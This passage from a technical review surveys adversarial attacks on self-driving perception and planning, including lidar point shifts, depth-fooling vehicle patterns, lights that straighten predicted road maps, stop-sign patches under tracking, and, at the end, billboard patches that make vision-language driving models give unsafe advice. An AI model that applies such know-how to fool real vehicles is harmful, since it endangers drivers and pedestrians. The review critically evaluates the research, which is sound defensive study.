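An attacker who has the network's weights can also calculate the detector's score and add it to the loss as a penalty. The attacker would then optimise for a patch that corrupts labels without producing extreme internal values, though this would probably make the patch weaker. Rossolini and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the detector, and they present the results as showing both strengths and weaknesses. Such an attacker needs the weights to make the patch anyway, because patches transfer so poorly, so keeping the detector secret adds little protection if its settings are stored with the network.

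## Attacks on lidar labels, depth estimates and road maps

A car can label its surroundings correctly and still misjudge where things are. It gets positions from lidar points, depth estimates and the map of lanes and road edges that it draws as it drives. Evidence for attacks on lidar labels comes mostly from recorded scans. Attacks on depth estimates and road maps have worked outdoors, although in the map trials the false map did not steer the car.

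### Pushing a lidar point into the next cell

A lidar scan is a list of points in space. Many networks that label these points first divide the space into small cells, called voxels, and record which ones contain points. Most of the space around a car is empty, so a sparse convolution network saves time by computing only at the occupied voxels.

Suppose an attacker can edit the scan and shift every point by up to ε along each of the three axes. With ε = 1 cm, a point can move at most 1.7 cm, diagonally. Most points stay in their voxels, but a point near a boundary may cross it, which can change where the network computes as well as its input. The network stops computing at the old voxel if the point was alone there, and starts computing at the new voxel if it was empty before.

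*Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of 3D Sparse Convolution Network* (Tao, Duan and colleagues, 2021) showed that a naive gradient attack is undermined when the network's structure depends on which voxels are occupied. The attacker calculates how a small shift of each point would change the error, assuming that the same voxels stay occupied. The shift changes which voxels are occupied, so the gradient no longer matches the altered network.

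Smaller steps don't reliably help. Tao, Duan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks* that smaller steps work when the error varies smoothly, but here it jumps whenever a voxel fills or empties. A gradient measured on one side of the jump doesn't measure the jump's size. The attack can cross the jump to a point where the network may do better than before, and then have trouble getting back.

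Write $x$ for the point coordinates, $\Phi$ for the result computed at one voxel, and $o$ for its occupancy, which is 1 or 0. The voxel contributes $o\,\Phi$, and the derivative has two terms:

$$\frac{\partial (o\,\Phi)}{\partial x}=o\,\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial o}{\partial x}\,\Phi$$

The naive attack uses only the first. The second describes the voxel filling or emptying, but $o$ is a step, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the boundary, where it is undefined. Tao and colleagues replace the step with a smooth curve. Along one axis, a point at distance $d$ from the voxel's centre, measured in voxel widths, counts as

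$$r=\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda(d-0.5)}}$$

For example, with λ = 20, a point 4 cm from the centre of a 10 cm wide voxel is 1 cm inside the boundary and has $d$ = 0.4 and $r$ = 0.88. Moving the point 2 cm outwards lowers $r$ to 0.12 for this voxel and raises it from 0.12 to 0.88 for the neighbour. The gradient now gives the direction in which to push the point before it crosses the boundary. The full formula multiplies the values for the three axes and then combines all nearby points as $1-\prod(1-r)$, so a voxel with several points counts as empty only once the attack has moved all of them out.

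Tao and colleagues tested this on SemanticKITTI, a set of labelled lidar scans of German streets, with a network called Cylinder3D. Its mean intersection over union (mIoU) is 66.9 without an attack. Under attack it was:

| Largest shift per axis | Random noise | Naive gradient | Dynamics-aware gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 64.7 | 36.9 | 31.2 |
| 2 cm | 50.5 | 25.6 | 19.9 |
| 5 cm | 18.7 | 10.9 | 7.3 |
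| 10 cm | 8.7 | 5.3 | 4.0 |

At 1 cm, random noise lowers the network's score by about 2 points, and the dynamics-aware attack lowers it by about 36. At 5 cm, random noise alone ruins the segmentation, so the attack does little further damage. A noisy enough sensor might do similar harm without an attacker.

The naive gradient also works better on street scans than the theory suggests. Accounting for occupancy lowers the score by only about 6 further points at 1 cm, whereas on indoor scans from ScanNet it lowered the score from 55.5 to 11.5. Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' inputs. Cylinder3D receives each point's coordinates as features, which gives the naive gradient a usable path back to the positions, while the indoor network received only colours.

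All these figures come from edited recordings. A lidar measures distance along a beam of known direction, so someone outside the car might change a point's distance but couldn't move it sideways. Shifting every point in a scan by a centimetre in a chosen direction requires access to the data after the sensor records it.

### Cardboard and false echoes

An attacker at the roadside can put a solid object in the path of a lidar's beams or use a laser to create false echoes. Most published tests of either method target object detectors, which draw a box around each vehicle or pedestrian.

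The main exception is *Adversarial Attacks against LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, by Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021). They placed simple objects, such as pieces of cardboard and road signs, at carefully chosen positions and reported a success rate above 90% in real driving environments. A board makes a few large changes to the scan, instead of the thousands of tiny ones made in the attack on recorded scans. It fills voxels that were empty and, because it blocks the beams, removes points from the voxels behind it.

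There seems to be no comparable road trial of laser spoofing against segmentation, and the results on detectors don't apply directly. A detector fails if it outputs one false box, whereas a segmentation network must assign the false points a class. A cautious planner may avoid an unexplained cluster of points whatever its label. Adding echoes therefore seems more likely to make a car brake unnecessarily than to hide a pedestrian.

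### Making a car look farther away

A single photograph doesn't determine distance. An object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ appears

$$h=\frac{fH}{Z}$$

pixels high, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. A car 1.5 metres tall at 20 metres therefore looks as tall as a 3-metre van at 40 metres. A network that estimates depth from one camera resolves this with cues that it learned in training, such as the usual size of cars and the place where the wheels meet the road.

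Small errors in these cues can cause large errors in estimated distance. If the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and its focal length $f$ is 1,000 pixels, a car's wheels touch the road 75 pixels below the horizon in the image at 20 metres and 58 pixels below it at 26 metres. A six-metre error in distance therefore corresponds to a shift of only 17 pixels.

An attacker puts a printed pattern on a vehicle, with colours adjusted to raise the estimated depth of the whole vehicle, including the parts the pattern doesn't cover. As with patches against segmentation, averaging over many simulated views helps the pattern keep working when distance and light change. The pattern doesn't alter the vehicle's outline or move its wheels, so some cues still indicate the right distance. The attack works if the network gives more weight to the misleading texture than to those cues.

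Cheng and colleagues used a patch that covered a ninth of a car's rear in *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (2022). In field tests on three routes, the patch caused a mean depth error of more than 6 metres. A 3D object detector that relied on the estimated depth found the car in 5% of video frames, compared with 91% without the patch. The missed detections are probably more dangerous than the depth error, because a planner can allow a margin for a wrong distance but not for a car that the detector misses.

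A flat patch works best when the vehicle is seen from behind. In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced 3D²Fool, which extends the attack to a texture that wraps around the vehicle. They report that it works across viewpoints and weather conditions, and that it caused depth errors of more than 10 metres when they printed the texture onto model vehicles. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, which is a large part of the time available for an emergency stop. Both attacks need a decorated vehicle in front of the victim, so the most likely collision is with the attacker's own car.

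Researchers have studied attacks on occupancy networks much less, and there seems to be no published road trial of one. A network that fills its grid from camera images alone should in principle share the weakness, since it also infers distance from appearance. A pattern that made a parked car appear six metres farther away would cause the network to mark the cells where the car stands as empty and cells behind it as occupied. Such networks usually combine images from several cameras, and often from several moments in time, which may correct some of the error.

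### Why a fork can turn into a straight road

The most detailed recent evidence is on online map construction. The networks usually work from cameras all around the car and draw the map as lines seen from above. In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that these networks tend to draw both sides of the road alike. At a fork, where one edge curves away and the other runs straight on, the network may draw two straight edges.

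They chose 100 symmetrical and 100 asymmetrical frames from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, and classified the maps that two networks produced from the unaltered images:

| Network | Symmetrical roads drawn as asymmetrical | Asymmetrical roads drawn as symmetrical |
|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 19 | 31 |
| VectorMapNet | 7 | 60 |

The paper's text gives 35 instead of 31 for MapTR. With either figure, MapTR also makes many errors in the other direction, so its bias is moderate, while VectorMapNet's is very strong.

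Lou and colleagues suggest three causes. First, asymmetrical roads make up only about a quarter of the training frames and a fifth of the validation frames. Second, the network predicts each line partly from the others, so when one edge isn't clearly visible, it copies the shape of the opposite edge. This is sensible on a straight road, and it probably helps when a parked lorry hides the kerb. Third, the network draws each line through about 20 freely placed points, and no rule stops it from drawing a curve as a straight line.

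A test of the network's confidence gives some support to the first cause. Lou and colleagues ran the network repeatedly with parts randomly switched off and measured how much its output varied. This uncertainty was 0.18 when the network wrongly drew an asymmetrical road as symmetrical and 0.46 when it drew an asymmetrical one. Because the output varied less when it was wrong, a planner couldn't use the network's confidence to spot these mistakes.

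An attacker can distort the road map a network predicts by hiding the place where one edge of the road starts to curve. The network then fills the gap with a copy of the other side. Lou and colleagues did this by placing either a bright light that dazzles the camera or a printed patch beside the road. They only needed to query the network for the light, but needed its weights for the patch. They aimed either to remove a turn from the map (**road straightening**) or to move the curve closer to the car (**early turn**). An early turn may make a planned path cut across the real kerb.

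The method first compares the curvature of the two edges to find asymmetrical places, and a vision-language model filters out false positives. It then gives priority to roadside positions close to the car's cameras and nearly in line with the start of the curve. A carmaker could use the first part alone to find difficult junctions for testing.

### From a false map to a planned route

Lou and colleagues passed the maps to a standard path planner and measured two failures. In the first, the planner finds no valid path to at least one of its goals. In the second, a planned path crosses the true road edge. The results for MapTR on 100 asymmetrical frames were:

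| Failure | No attack | Light, random search | Light, their method | Patch, random search | Patch, their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal unreachable, road straightening | 27% | 34% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| Path crosses the road edge, early turn | 10% | 22% | 27% | 11% | 21% |

According to the abstract, the attacks make up to 44% of targeted routes unreachable, but 27% were already unreachable, so the attack adds 17 percentage points. For early turns, a random search for the light's position achieves 12 of those 17 points. Searching for a good position matters more for straightening, and for patches in general.

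These increases came with fairly small changes in average precision (AP), the usual map score, which measures how many predicted lines lie close enough to true ones. The early-turn attack with a light lowered the AP for road edges only from 48.9 to 46.2, while the share of unsafe paths rose from 10% to 27%. Like mIoU, AP can change little even when there is an error in the one place that matters to the planner.

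Attacks also work on symmetrical roads, but less well. When Lou and colleagues used a light simply to cause as much error as possible, the AP for road edges fell from 60.4 to 52.0 on symmetrical roads and from 48.9 to 38.6 on asymmetrical ones. Planned paths moved by an average of 0.26 and 0.44 metres, respectively.

Straightening attacks also transferred to another network. Patches computed on MapTR raised the share of frames with an unreachable goal from 58% to 73% for VectorMapNet, and lights raised it to 66%. Patches against segmentation barely transferred, possibly because they rely on details of one network, whereas map networks share a bias, so hiding the turn affects all of them. Early-turn attacks did not transfer, and the rate of unsafe paths stayed at about 25%.

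For the physical trial, Lou and colleagues used a test car on closed roads in an industrial park. They photographed eight asymmetrical places (the paper's introduction says five) from the same position with and without an attack, and gave the pictures to MapTR. The number of places where the map showed the intended error was:

| Goal | No attack | Light | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road straightening | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
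| Early turn | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The straightening attack worked nearly everywhere, and in one place the network made the same error without an attack. The attack removed a car park entrance from the map in one example and a merging lane in another. The early-turn attack was much less reliable, and one of its successes was a map with the right-hand edge missing.

In a smaller test in cloudy weather, straightening worked in both places with either the light or the patch. At night the camera could hardly see the patch, so only the light worked, and only for straightening. A passing vehicle that briefly blocked the view of the turn also caused the error without any attack, which supports the explanation that hiding the turn causes the error.

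The trial measured maps made at one position per place, so it doesn't show what a moving car would do. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the effect fades once the car has passed the light or patch. A straightened map might make a car miss its turning and take a longer route, which is inconvenient but unlikely to be dangerous. It is more worrying if the turn appears late and the car brakes hard, which a single-frame test can't measure.

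### Shadows and wet roads

A flashlight or a garish board is easy to notice. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, looked for ordinary-looking changes, such as shadows and wet patches, that cause the same kind of error. Their method, MIRAGE, uses a diffusion model, an image generator that in this case had learned from real driving scenes:

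1. Convert the images from all six cameras into the generator's compressed code.
2. Change the code slightly, add some noise, and let the generator redraw the images. The generator also receives the road layout, which should keep the lanes and edges where they were.
3. Run the mapping network on the redrawn images and measure how close its map is to the error that the attacker wants.
4. Use the gradient to adjust the code, within a fixed limit.
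5. Repeat for 30 rounds.

A second loss term rewards changes that match a phrase such as "a wet road surface". The method requires the mapping network's weights, so it suits a developer better than an outsider.

Wang and colleagues tried to remove real road edges from MapTR's output and to add false ones, using 100 nuScenes scenes for each. They compared MIRAGE with projected gradient descent (PGD) on the pixels and with Lou and colleagues' patch:

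| Attack | Removal: change in edges found per scene | Removal: planned path leaves the road | Addition: change in edges found per scene | Addition: false stop or swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on pixels | −5.9 | 55% | −1.8 | 25% |
| Patch | −1.6 | 39% | −0.1 | 5% |
| MIRAGE | −4.7 | 52% | +1.9 | 33% |

MapTR found eight to nine edges per scene before the attacks. MIRAGE removed more than half of them and was the only method that added new ones. Here "leaves the road" means the path crosses an edge that MapTR found in the clean images, which may not be a true edge.

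The headline claim that MIRAGE corrupts 96% of planned trajectories means much less than it seems to, because it counts every scene in which the planned path became worse by any amount. By this measure, the much weaker patch scores 95% for removal and 87% for addition, although in the addition case it hardly changed the number of edges.

The main comparison also doesn't control for the effect of redrawing a scene with an image generator, which might confuse the mapping network even without a search for errors. In a test on three scenes, MIRAGE still removed 45% of the edges when Wang and colleagues cut the permitted change to the code to about a sixth. That could mean that tiny changes are enough, or that the redrawing itself removes some of the edges.

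Filters designed to remove adversarial noise helped less against MIRAGE than against the PGD attack. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, raised the number of edges found after the PGD attack from 2.3 to 7.0 per scene, close to the original 8.1. After MIRAGE, the filter raised the number only from 3.4 to 5.1. A diffusion-based filter removed 78% of the false edges MIRAGE had added, but the median filter removed only 32% and JPEG compression 7%. This fits the results on reconstruction, where filters that removed fine texture did little against coarse changes.

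It is less certain that the images look natural. Two vision-language models classified 80% and 84% of the MIRAGE images as realistic, compared with at least 96% of the original photographs and less than 10% of those with a patch. The two models ranked the attacks in the same order, but their classifications of individual images often differed, and no people rated the images. The method also doesn't force a shadow to continue correctly from one camera's view to the next, so a plausible image can still show a shadow that no object could cast.

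Wang and colleagues tried one physical test, on a private road. They ran MIRAGE on images of the road, chalked the rough shape of the resulting patterns onto the asphalt, and drove past again. In the removal test, the lane divider disappeared from the map but both road edges remained. In the addition test, a false pedestrian crossing and a fragment of a false edge appeared. They call this a proof of concept, which is a fair description because they used only a few drawings and made the second pass at a different time of day from the original images. They also report no test with an arbitrary chalk pattern, so any unusual marks on the road might have confused MapTR.

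MIRAGE is more convincing as a way to find weaknesses than as a practical attack, since nobody can make a shadow appear on demand. MapTR also makes such errors without an attack. It missed at least one road edge or divider in 97.5% of 6,008 unaltered nuScenes samples, although most of these errors were minor. Wang and colleagues then picked three groups of the 50 worst samples. In the worst group, the planned path left the road 28% of the time.

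### Why a second light helps

Lou and colleagues' attack sometimes fails however well the attacker places the light. In *TwinIR*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a common pattern in these failures. The light hid the turning edge, but another curved edge remained in view, and the network used it to restore the turn. The network's tendency to copy shapes between lines, which makes the attack possible, can therefore also make it fail.

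TwinIR places its lights according to each road edge's role. At a fork, the attacker wants the map to show one curved edge of the side road as straight. The network can still recover the turn from the side road's other edge, which has the same curve. The straight edge across the main road supports the false map, so the attacker leaves it visible. TwinIR puts one light on the first curved edge and searches for a position for a second light on the other. It keeps the second light only if doing so brings the map closer to the intended error. When the intended error is an early turn, the edges switch roles, so the second light hides the straight edge.

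TwinIR uses near-infrared light, which people barely see but many camera sensors record. In simulation on the same 100 nuScenes frames, the results were:

| Network | Goal unreachable: no attack, one light, two lights | Path crosses the road edge: no attack, one light, two lights |
|---|---|---|
| MGMap | 26%, 40%, 51% | 13%, 26%, 32% |
| MapTR | 27%, 44%, 55% | 10%, 27%, 30% |
| DAMap | 26%, 41%, 53% | 14%, 25%, 33% |

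The second light makes another 11 to 12 frames in a hundred unreachable. The gain for early turns is smaller, and for MapTR it is three frames. Hu and colleagues say that both attacks used the same number of queries, but their listed settings allow 400 candidate positions for the first light and another 400 for the second, so some of the gain may come from the longer search.

A better argument for their explanation is that extra lights add almost nothing to the attack. For MapTR under road straightening, the mean AP over all line types was 40.1 with one light, 38.1 with two and 37.5 with five. If the attack worked by dazzling more of the image, each extra light should have lowered the score by more than this.

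The physical evidence is limited. Hu and colleagues tested a vehicle at a fixed position in a closed field. They show example maps in which the road became straighter or the turn moved closer, but don't report how many attempts succeeded or failed. The cameras also had no infrared-blocking filters. Cameras with these filters would record much less of the beam, so the attack might fail completely on a car that uses them.

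### When another sensor should have noticed

The usual defence against these attacks is sensor fusion, which combines several kinds of sensor so that one can correct another. It is a strong defence against attacks on depth estimates. A lidar measures the distance to a decorated car directly, whatever the car's colours, and a planner that receives 20 metres from the lidar and 26 from the camera can slow down and use the smaller figure. This doesn't help cars without lidar or radar.

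For road maps, fusion helps less than one might expect. Lou and colleagues attacked GeMap, a mapping network that comes in a camera-only version and a version with lidar. They altered only the camera images:

| GeMap's input | Goal unreachable: no attack, light, patch | Path crosses the road edge: no attack, light, patch |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 19%, 36%, 39% | 10%, 26%, 21% |
| Cameras and lidar | 15%, 27%, 26% | 10%, 18%, 16% |

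Lidar roughly halves the increase in unsafe paths. It reduces the increase in unreachable goals from 17 to 12 points with the light and from 20 to 11 points with the patch. The remaining increases occurred even though the lidar data were intact. Lou and colleagues conclude that the network still depends on the cameras to recognise the parts of a map. That seems reasonable, since a kerb may be only a few centimetres high and a painted line has no height. The network was also trained on recordings in which both sensors were working, so training did little to teach it which sensor to rely on when they disagree.

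The test was digital, which makes its results harder to interpret. A real board beside the road would also appear in the lidar scan as a flat object, which might reduce the network's errors or add to them.

An attacker can also target both sensors. Hu and colleagues note that earlier attacks defeated fusion in object detection by giving the camera and lidar consistent false evidence. Lou and colleagues propose combining a light with false lidar echoes to create a matching false edge, but they did not test this. The combined attack would require much better aim and timing than a light on a tripod, so fusion at least makes an attack more difficult.

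Driving networks that plan directly from images offer no clear protection, but the evidence conflicts. Lou and colleagues attacked VAD, which builds a road map as an intermediate step, and report that the average error of its planned path rose from 0.77 to about 3.7 metres. All four combinations of goal and method gave errors between 3.69 and 3.71 metres, which is odd for attacks whose effects on MapTR differed so much. Wang and colleagues gave VAD images made to attack MapTR, and its path moved by only 0.54 metres with MIRAGE and 0.46 with the patch. The gap may be partly because Wang and colleagues never optimised against VAD, but the larger figure needs an independent check.

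Lou and colleagues got mixed results from training MapTR further on the 2,471 asymmetrical frames in its training set. Under the straightening attack, the share of frames with an unreachable goal fell from 44% to 33% when the attack used a light, but only to 41% when it used a patch. Under the early-turn attack, the rate of unsafe paths fell from 26% to 21% with a light and rose from 17% to 18% with a patch. More examples of forks evidently help the network predict road layout hidden by glare, but do little against a patch computed to mislead it.

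A car could also compare its new map with an older one. If last month's map shows a car park entrance and today's shows an unbroken kerb, either someone has rebuilt the road or the new map is wrong, and in both cases the car should slow down and check again. However, Lou and colleagues point out that some carmakers combine the maps from many cars into a shared one, so a false map could spread to every vehicle that uses the shared map. Correct maps from other cars might outweigh the false one, unless the light stayed in place for weeks.

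## Tests on complete driving systems and vehicles on sale

An error in a perception network's output does not always change how the car drives. The planner rarely acts on a single frame, data from another sensor may conflict with the camera's, and the error may occur at a distance where it does not matter. Most studies that measure an attack's effect on braking or steering use object detectors. They provide indirect evidence about segmentation, although similar software would process a segmentation network's output.

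### What tracking does to an attack

A tracker links detections of the same object across frames and keeps track of the object when the detector briefly misses it. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes a tracker with two settings. The tracker starts following an object after $H$ detections in a row and drops it after $R$ misses in a row. Baidu's driving system Apollo uses $H=4$ and $R=6$, and one research tracker uses $R=40$.

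Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in a fixed share of frames, independently from frame to frame. The chance that it hides the sign throughout a given run of frames is:

| Share of frames hidden | 6 frames in a row | 40 frames in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | practically 0% |
| 90% | 53% | 1% |
| 98% | 89% | 45% |

An attack that works in most frames can have almost no effect on the car. Real errors tend to cluster, though, which makes long runs of misses more likely than if errors in each frame were independent. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking makes attacks harder but doesn't stop a carefully made one.

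The missed detections must also occur at the right distance from the stop sign. At 30 mph, Wang and colleagues' simulated car needs about 15 metres to stop, so the tracker must have lost the sign before the car gets that close. Adding lidar as a second sensor helps more with pedestrians than with signs, because it records a person's body directly but records a stop sign mostly as a flat plate.

### The sceptical case from 2017

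Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that camera movement alone defeats the attack. They computed three kinds of perturbation for stop signs against YOLO, a fast object detector, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them. YOLO detected signs altered by the multi-step attack 45% as often as clean ones from half a metre away, and 96% as often from 1.5 metres, where the fine pattern had blurred away.

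Lu and colleagues then attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running YOLO on two frames per second. YOLO classified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and as a stop sign in the others. They concluded that a majority vote over recent frames should be enough to protect the car.

The test had no planner or brakes, so Lu and colleagues argued for the majority vote without demonstrating it. The attacks were also weak. None of the patterns had been optimised for more than one distance, and Lu and colleagues concede that their loss was inefficient because it also targeted outputs unrelated to the sign. One of their own results counts against their conclusion, because a coarser pattern, made against a sign classifier, became more effective with distance. It cut YOLO's relative detection rate to 70% at half a metre and to 23%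 at 1.5 metres.

Four researchers ended an earlier paper by asking whether anyone could make a pattern that works from most viewpoints. Five months later, three of them partly answered yes in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They fooled two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and produced physical objects that worked, though the changes had to be large.

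### Stop signs in a complete pipeline

Wang and colleagues tested the sceptical argument with tracking, planning and control included. They printed full-size stop signs for five published combinations of attack and detector, then filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres along the path a car would take to measure the detection rate for each stretch of road. In a driving simulator, they gave the car's software the sign's true position but randomly deleted detections to match those rates. The remaining detections went through a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and the speed controller of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system.

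At 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs for each combination, the car never ran a stop sign. Averaged over all distances, the attacks had hidden the sign in 5% to 71% of frames. (Zero violations in ten runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about a quarter, so any single cell of the result is weaker than it looks.)

Most of the 71% success rate for RP₂, a sticker attack on the old detector YOLOv2, comes from signs the detector would have missed anyway. The figure is an average over nine stretches of road, and in the five farthest, YOLOv2 never detects even a clean sign. Wang and colleagues give no baseline, but their detection rates imply an average miss rate of 66% for a clean sign over the same stretches. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

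YOLOv2's results are also inconsistent. A car at 35 mph needs about 20 metres to stop, and YOLOv2 detected nothing beyond 20 metres, yet Wang and colleagues report no violations at any speed when there was no attack. Their later results, which they say include only cases in which the unattacked car always stopped, leave out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph.

### Designing the attack for the car

Wang and colleagues then changed how the attacker trains the patch. A sign's width in the image, $s$, is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the number of frames in which the sign has a given size is proportional to $1/s^2$. For example, if the sign grows from 30 to 60 pixels as the car drives from 40 to 20 metres away, it grows from 60 to 120 pixels over the next 10 metres. Two-thirds of these frames therefore show the sign at less than 60 pixels, but an attacker who samples all sizes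 equally, as earlier work did, gives those smaller sizes only a third of the training.

The other change restricts training to the stretch of road that matters, from the distance at which the detector first sees the sign to the distance at which the car can no longer stop. The share of runs in which the car ran the stop sign was:

| Detector and speed | Original attack | Realistic sizes | Critical distances | Both |
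|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv3, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| YOLOv5, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5, 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

The 10% figure for YOLOv5 at 25 mph also depended on an extra term that smooths the pattern. The attack works better at higher speeds because the car has to decide to brake while the sign still looks small. So the original attacks failed more because of how researchers had trained their patches than because of any protection built into the car.

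Even the original attacks sometimes succeeded. Wang and colleagues varied the braking limit in tests with YOLOv5 at 35 mph. The original attack caused no violations at 6.0 m/s², but at 3.4 m/s² it caused them in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. Gentler braking takes about 36 metres instead of 20, so the car has to detect the sign from farther away, where this attack is more effective. It hid the sign in 96% of frames between 30 and 35 metres, compared with 12% between 20 and 25 metres. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the car ran the sign at the gentler setting without any attack, so the detector may have missed the sign in some of these runs even without the attack.

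Pedestrians were easier to hide. An existing T-shirt pattern led to a collision in 47% of simulated runs on average, and an improved version led to one in 82%. For this test, Wang and colleagues pasted the pattern digitally into videos of people rather than printing a shirt. The claim that earlier attacks have no effect on the whole system therefore holds for little beyond stop signs and a car that brakes hard.

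Deleting detections independently may also have made the car look more robust. If a real patch hides a sign from the detector for one second and then fails for the next, its average success rate is 50%, but a tracker that drops objects after six misses in a row would lose the sign. Replaying the recorded sequences of hits and misses would have tested this.

### Planners that pick a path from a list

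Newer planners compute a path directly from camera images. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four of them, DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS. Each has a fixed list of candidate paths, from 20 in DiffusionDrive to 16,384 in one version of GTRS. The network scores every candidate, and the planner returns the highest-scoring one. As tested, no later step checks whether that path would hit something.

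A planner that picks the highest-scoring path is easy to attack when two scores are close. If a safe path scores 5.0 and a path into the car ahead scores 4.8, lowering the first score and raising the second by slightly more than 0.1 each makes the planner choose the collision. Picking the top score has no useful gradient, so during the attack Bouzidi and colleagues replace it with an average of all paths, weighted by score. They then optimize the attack for dangerous plans that drive far ahead without swerving, drift sideways or change speed abruptly, which requires no correct labels.

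They tested the attack on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths on recorded drives. With changes of up to 8/255 to the front camera's image, the share of scenes with a collision that was the car's fault rose from 1% to 38% for DiffusionDrive, and from between 8% and 11% to between 26% and 51% for the GTRS planners. Attacks that merely maximised the planner's ordinary training error did less damage in nearly every case. (The conclusion of the paper gives 60.4% as the highest collision rate, but in the results that figure is one planner's rate of leaving the road.)

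NAVSIM simulates how a car would follow the chosen path but doesn't give the planner new images along the way, so Bouzidi and colleagues somewhat overstate the test when they call its scoring closed-loop. A real planner would choose a new path a fraction of a second later, and the attacker would have to fool it again.

They also present a theorem to explain the weakness. Let $m$ be the safe path's lead in score over a dangerous one, and let $L$ be an upper limit on how fast any score can change as the network's internal features change. They state that a feature change larger than $m/(2L)$ is enough to switch the plan. But because $L$ is an upper limit, their proof shows only that a change smaller than $m/(2L)$ can't switch the plan, and a larger one may or may not. That would make a decent robustness certificate, but it doesn't prove that the planners are vulnerable, so the evidence for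 that has to come from the experiments.

### One driving log and many

The same study includes a patch on the back of a nearby vehicle. Its results are very different for one driving log, or recorded drive, and for half of the benchmark's test logs. The share of scenes with an at-fault collision was:

| Planner | One log: no patch, random patch, optimised patch | Many logs: no patch, random patch, optimised patch |
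|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 16.7%, 25.0%, 33.3% | 1.3%, 2.2%, 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 8.3%, 8.3%, 25.0% | 9.3%, 9.2%, 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 16.7%, 16.7%, 25.0% | 2.6%, 2.6%, 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 8.3%, 8.3%, 33.3% | 0.7%, 0.7%, 2.9% |

Every figure for the single log is a multiple of one-twelfth, which suggests that the log contained twelve scenes. GTRS-DP's jump from 8.3% to 25.0% would then mean two more collisions. Over many logs, its collision rate rose by only 1.3 percentage points. The exception is DiffusionDrive, whose tenfold increase over many logs is a serious result.

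Bouzidi and colleagues report that the optimised patch had a 100% success rate against all four planners on the single log. They count an attack as successful if the driving score falls by any amount. By this rule, the random patch also scored 100% against GTRS-Aug, where the driving score fell by 0.01% and the number of collisions stayed the same. They call this result spurious. The random patch also scored 100% against DiffusionDrive, where it did cause some damage, but their text doesn't mention this result.

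The success rates over many logs all correspond to whole numbers out of 67, so successes seem to have been counted per log, not per scene. If so, the rate on a single log can only be 0% or 100%. Over many logs, the random patch counted as a success 42% to 55% of the time, which is close to chance, because almost any change to an image moves the score slightly up or down. The optimised patch reached 51% to 69%. Against GTRS-Aug, it beat the random patch by only three points on this measure, yet it more than tripled the collision rate. An audit should count an attack as a success only if it causes a set minimum of harm, and should always test a random patch too.

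Bouzidi and colleagues call their patch physical, but they pasted it into recorded images, scaled to half the height and width of the nearest vehicle, which was 5 to 10 metres away. They rotated and resized it during training, as earlier work on printed patches did, but they describe no trial with a printed patch or a camera. According to their protocol, they also trained a separate patch for each log and tested it on the same log, so the results don't show whether a patch would work on a street it wasn't trained on.

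Perturbations computed on DiffusionDrive had almost no effect on the GTRS planners, and vice versa, so an attacker would need to know which planner the car uses. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest adding a fixed geometric check between the scores and the steering. This seems sensible, and a car on sale may well have one, but a check that gets the positions of other vehicles from the same attacked camera image could make the same mistake.

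### Driving models that answer in words

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in camera images and describes the scene and the next action in text. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) attacked three of these systems in the CARLA simulator. In one test, they put a one-square-metre patch on a bus shelter beside a crossing, with a pedestrian in the road. In the other, they put a two-by-one-metre patch on a motorway billboard to try to make the model steer right, into a concrete barrier.

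The attacker used only queries and, as in AdvSplat, estimated a gradient from random changes. The loss compares each answer with a target sentence, such as a statement that the road is clear. Fernandez and colleagues estimate about 6,000 queries per patch, but each candidate also appears under five random changes of position and lighting, so the true number may be closer to 30,000.

| Model | Unsafe advice, no patch | Unsafe advice at the crossing | Unsafe advice on the motorway | Frames mentioning the pedestrian: no patch, patch |
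|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92%, 21% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 90%, 35% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 95%, 48% |

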